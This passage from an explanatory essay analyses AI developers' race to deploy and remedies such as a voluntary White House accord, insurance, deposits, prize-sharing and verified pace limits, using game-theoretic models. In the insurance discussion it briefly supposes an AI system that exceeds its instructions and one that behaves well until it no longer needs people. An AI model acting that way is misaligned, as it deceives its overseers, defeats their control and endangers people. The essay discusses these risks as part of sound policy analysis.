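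Anthropic did make one commitment without waiting for the others, to let outside evaluators work inside the company. Altman pledged that OpenAI would match it, according to ANI's *Sam Altman, Elon Musk endorse Dario Amodei's suggestion to slow pace of AI development* (2026). Such a commitment is better evidence of willingness to cooperate, because evaluators could reveal things that would delay a release. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that the industry did not need to slow down together, although Meta had delayed one of its own models over safety concerns.

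On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a White House accord that provides for internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee. The accord is voluntary and has no legal force, so a company that planned to ignore it could also have signed. There would be better evidence that the companies will follow it if an auditor's objection ever stopped a profitable release.

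Earlier industries had mixed results with self-regulation. Askell and colleagues compare the American nuclear industry's inspection body with the chemical industry's Responsible Care programme. Researchers generally consider the nuclear body more successful, perhaps because a government regulator can monitor it and impose real penalties. The White House accord has no such regulator.

### Making developers pay

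The usual remedy for harm to other people is to make whoever causes it pay. In the first section's example, a release earns the developer $1 billion but carries a 1 per cent risk of damage far beyond the $20 billion that the developer has to lose. Full legal liability doesn't change the developer's decision, because a court can't collect more than the developer has. Lawyers call such a company judgment-proof.

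Compulsory insurance can close part of this gap. If the law required cover for $100 billion, an insurer that knew the risk would charge at least $1 billion, which would take all the profit from the release. If better testing reduced the risk to 0.1 per cent, the premium could fall to $100 million and the release would be worthwhile again, so the developer would have a reason to pay for testing before anyone was hurt.

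Insurance can also make companies less careful, because someone else pays for their accidents. If the insurer could not tell a careful developer from a careless one and charged both $1 billion, testing would no longer reduce the premium. Trout (2025), in *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?*, finds that insurers in other industries have sometimes enforced good safety standards and sometimes underpriced risks to win customers. He recommends requiring insurance only for catastrophes, with one specialised insurer for the few largest developers. Ideally, those developers would own the insurer together. Each would then have a reason to watch its rivals, because it would share the cost of their accidents.

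Trout works for a company that insures AI, so he has a commercial interest in the idea, though he says his employer did not fund the research. More fundamentally, insurers, like investors, have no financial reason to price the risk of extinction. Insurance can reduce that risk only if the same precautions prevent both smaller disasters and extinction. That is plausible for a system that often exceeds its instructions, but less so for one that behaves well until it no longer needs people, because such a system might cause no earlier accidents.

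Deposits avoid the problem of collecting money afterwards. Tan proposes that developers hand over a large sum before deployment and lose it if they release a system without an independent safety certificate, whether or not anything goes wrong. In his equation, however, the developer loses the deposit only if the system proves unsafe. The difference is large, as the table shows for several changes to the race, assuming an investment of 10, a follower's share of 0.2 and a 0.8 chance of safety.

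| Change to the race | Deployment starts at a prize of |
|---|---|
| None | 20.8 |
| Leader pays 50 if the system proves unsafe | 41.7 |
| Leader loses a deposit of 50 for any uncertified release | 125 |
| Follower's share rises from 0.2 to 0.4 | 62.5 |
| Players share the prize equally | Never |
| Chance of safety rises from 0.8 to 0.9 | 18.5 |

A penalty that is certain deters the leader much more than one it has a one-in-five chance of paying. But the deposit works only if certification is reliable, because a careless certifier would let dangerous systems through without penalising the developer. Tan calculates that if the follower gets nothing, the payment for an unsafe system must be twice the loss each player would suffer in a catastrophe. He admits that nobody could raise such a sum if the catastrophe were global ruin. A smaller deposit would still help, though a developer might forfeit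 it if winning the race would bring lasting dominance.

Liability, insurance and deposits all work badly if they apply to only one side. If American companies faced a liability of 50 and a foreign rival faced none, the American companies would not deploy until the prize reached 41.7, while the rival would deploy at a prize of 20.8.

### Changing the race itself

Sharing the prize removes the reason to hurry. In Tan's model, if the shared loss is 100, a follower's share of 0.4 makes the two players wait until the prize is large enough for them to break even together. Developers could arrange such sharing through a windfall clause, a binding promise to distribute extraordinary profits from AI. They would have to make the promise before anyone knew who would win, because the winner would have little reason to make it later. If they shared the prize equally, leading would be no better than following,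 however large the prize, which could also delay safe and useful systems.

Public funding for safety research avoids a different problem. When one company discovers how to make AI safer, its rivals can often use the discovery too, so each has a reason to let the others pay for it. In the last row of the table, safer technology makes players deploy slightly sooner, because they are more likely to collect the prize, but the chance of catastrophe falls by half. The race also becomes less wasteful. If the shared loss is 100, the prize at which the players together break even falls from 62.5 to 33.3, much closer to the prize at which they deploy.

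Safety research helps more in the model by Fudenberg and Koh, because it reduces what a company gives up by pacing. If safety research moved at three-quarters of full speed instead of half, the lower cut-off in the earlier example would fall from 2 to 1 per cent a year. Companies could then keep an agreement to go slowly at risks where they would otherwise race. Spending on safety research has this effect only if it speeds up the research, which may depend more on time or on access to the newest systems.

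Agreed limits on pace deal directly with rivalry, but each company has to know that the others are keeping to them. This is hard to check because developers use their newest systems internally before releasing them. In the same example, suppose the yearly risk of disaster is 2.1 per cent, just above the lower cut-off. A company gains by cheating if it can hide its progress for more than about 13 months, because it then has a lasting lead by the time its rival responds. At a risk of 3 per cent, it would have to hide its progress for nearly 12 years. Outside evaluators who can see internal systems are therefore most useful when the risk is only just high enough to make companies cautious.

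Monitoring can also backfire near the end of a race. Tan warns that a player that learns its rival is about to deploy may rush out an unsafe system. He therefore recommends combining verification with prize-sharing, so that the player that is behind has less to fear from losing.

An imperfect agreement can still be useful. If the shared loss in Tan's race is 1,000 and a player is 99 per cent sure that its rival will deploy, a prize of 24.9 is enough for it to go first. If an agreement reduces that confidence to 90 per cent, the player needs a prize of 60.5 to go first.
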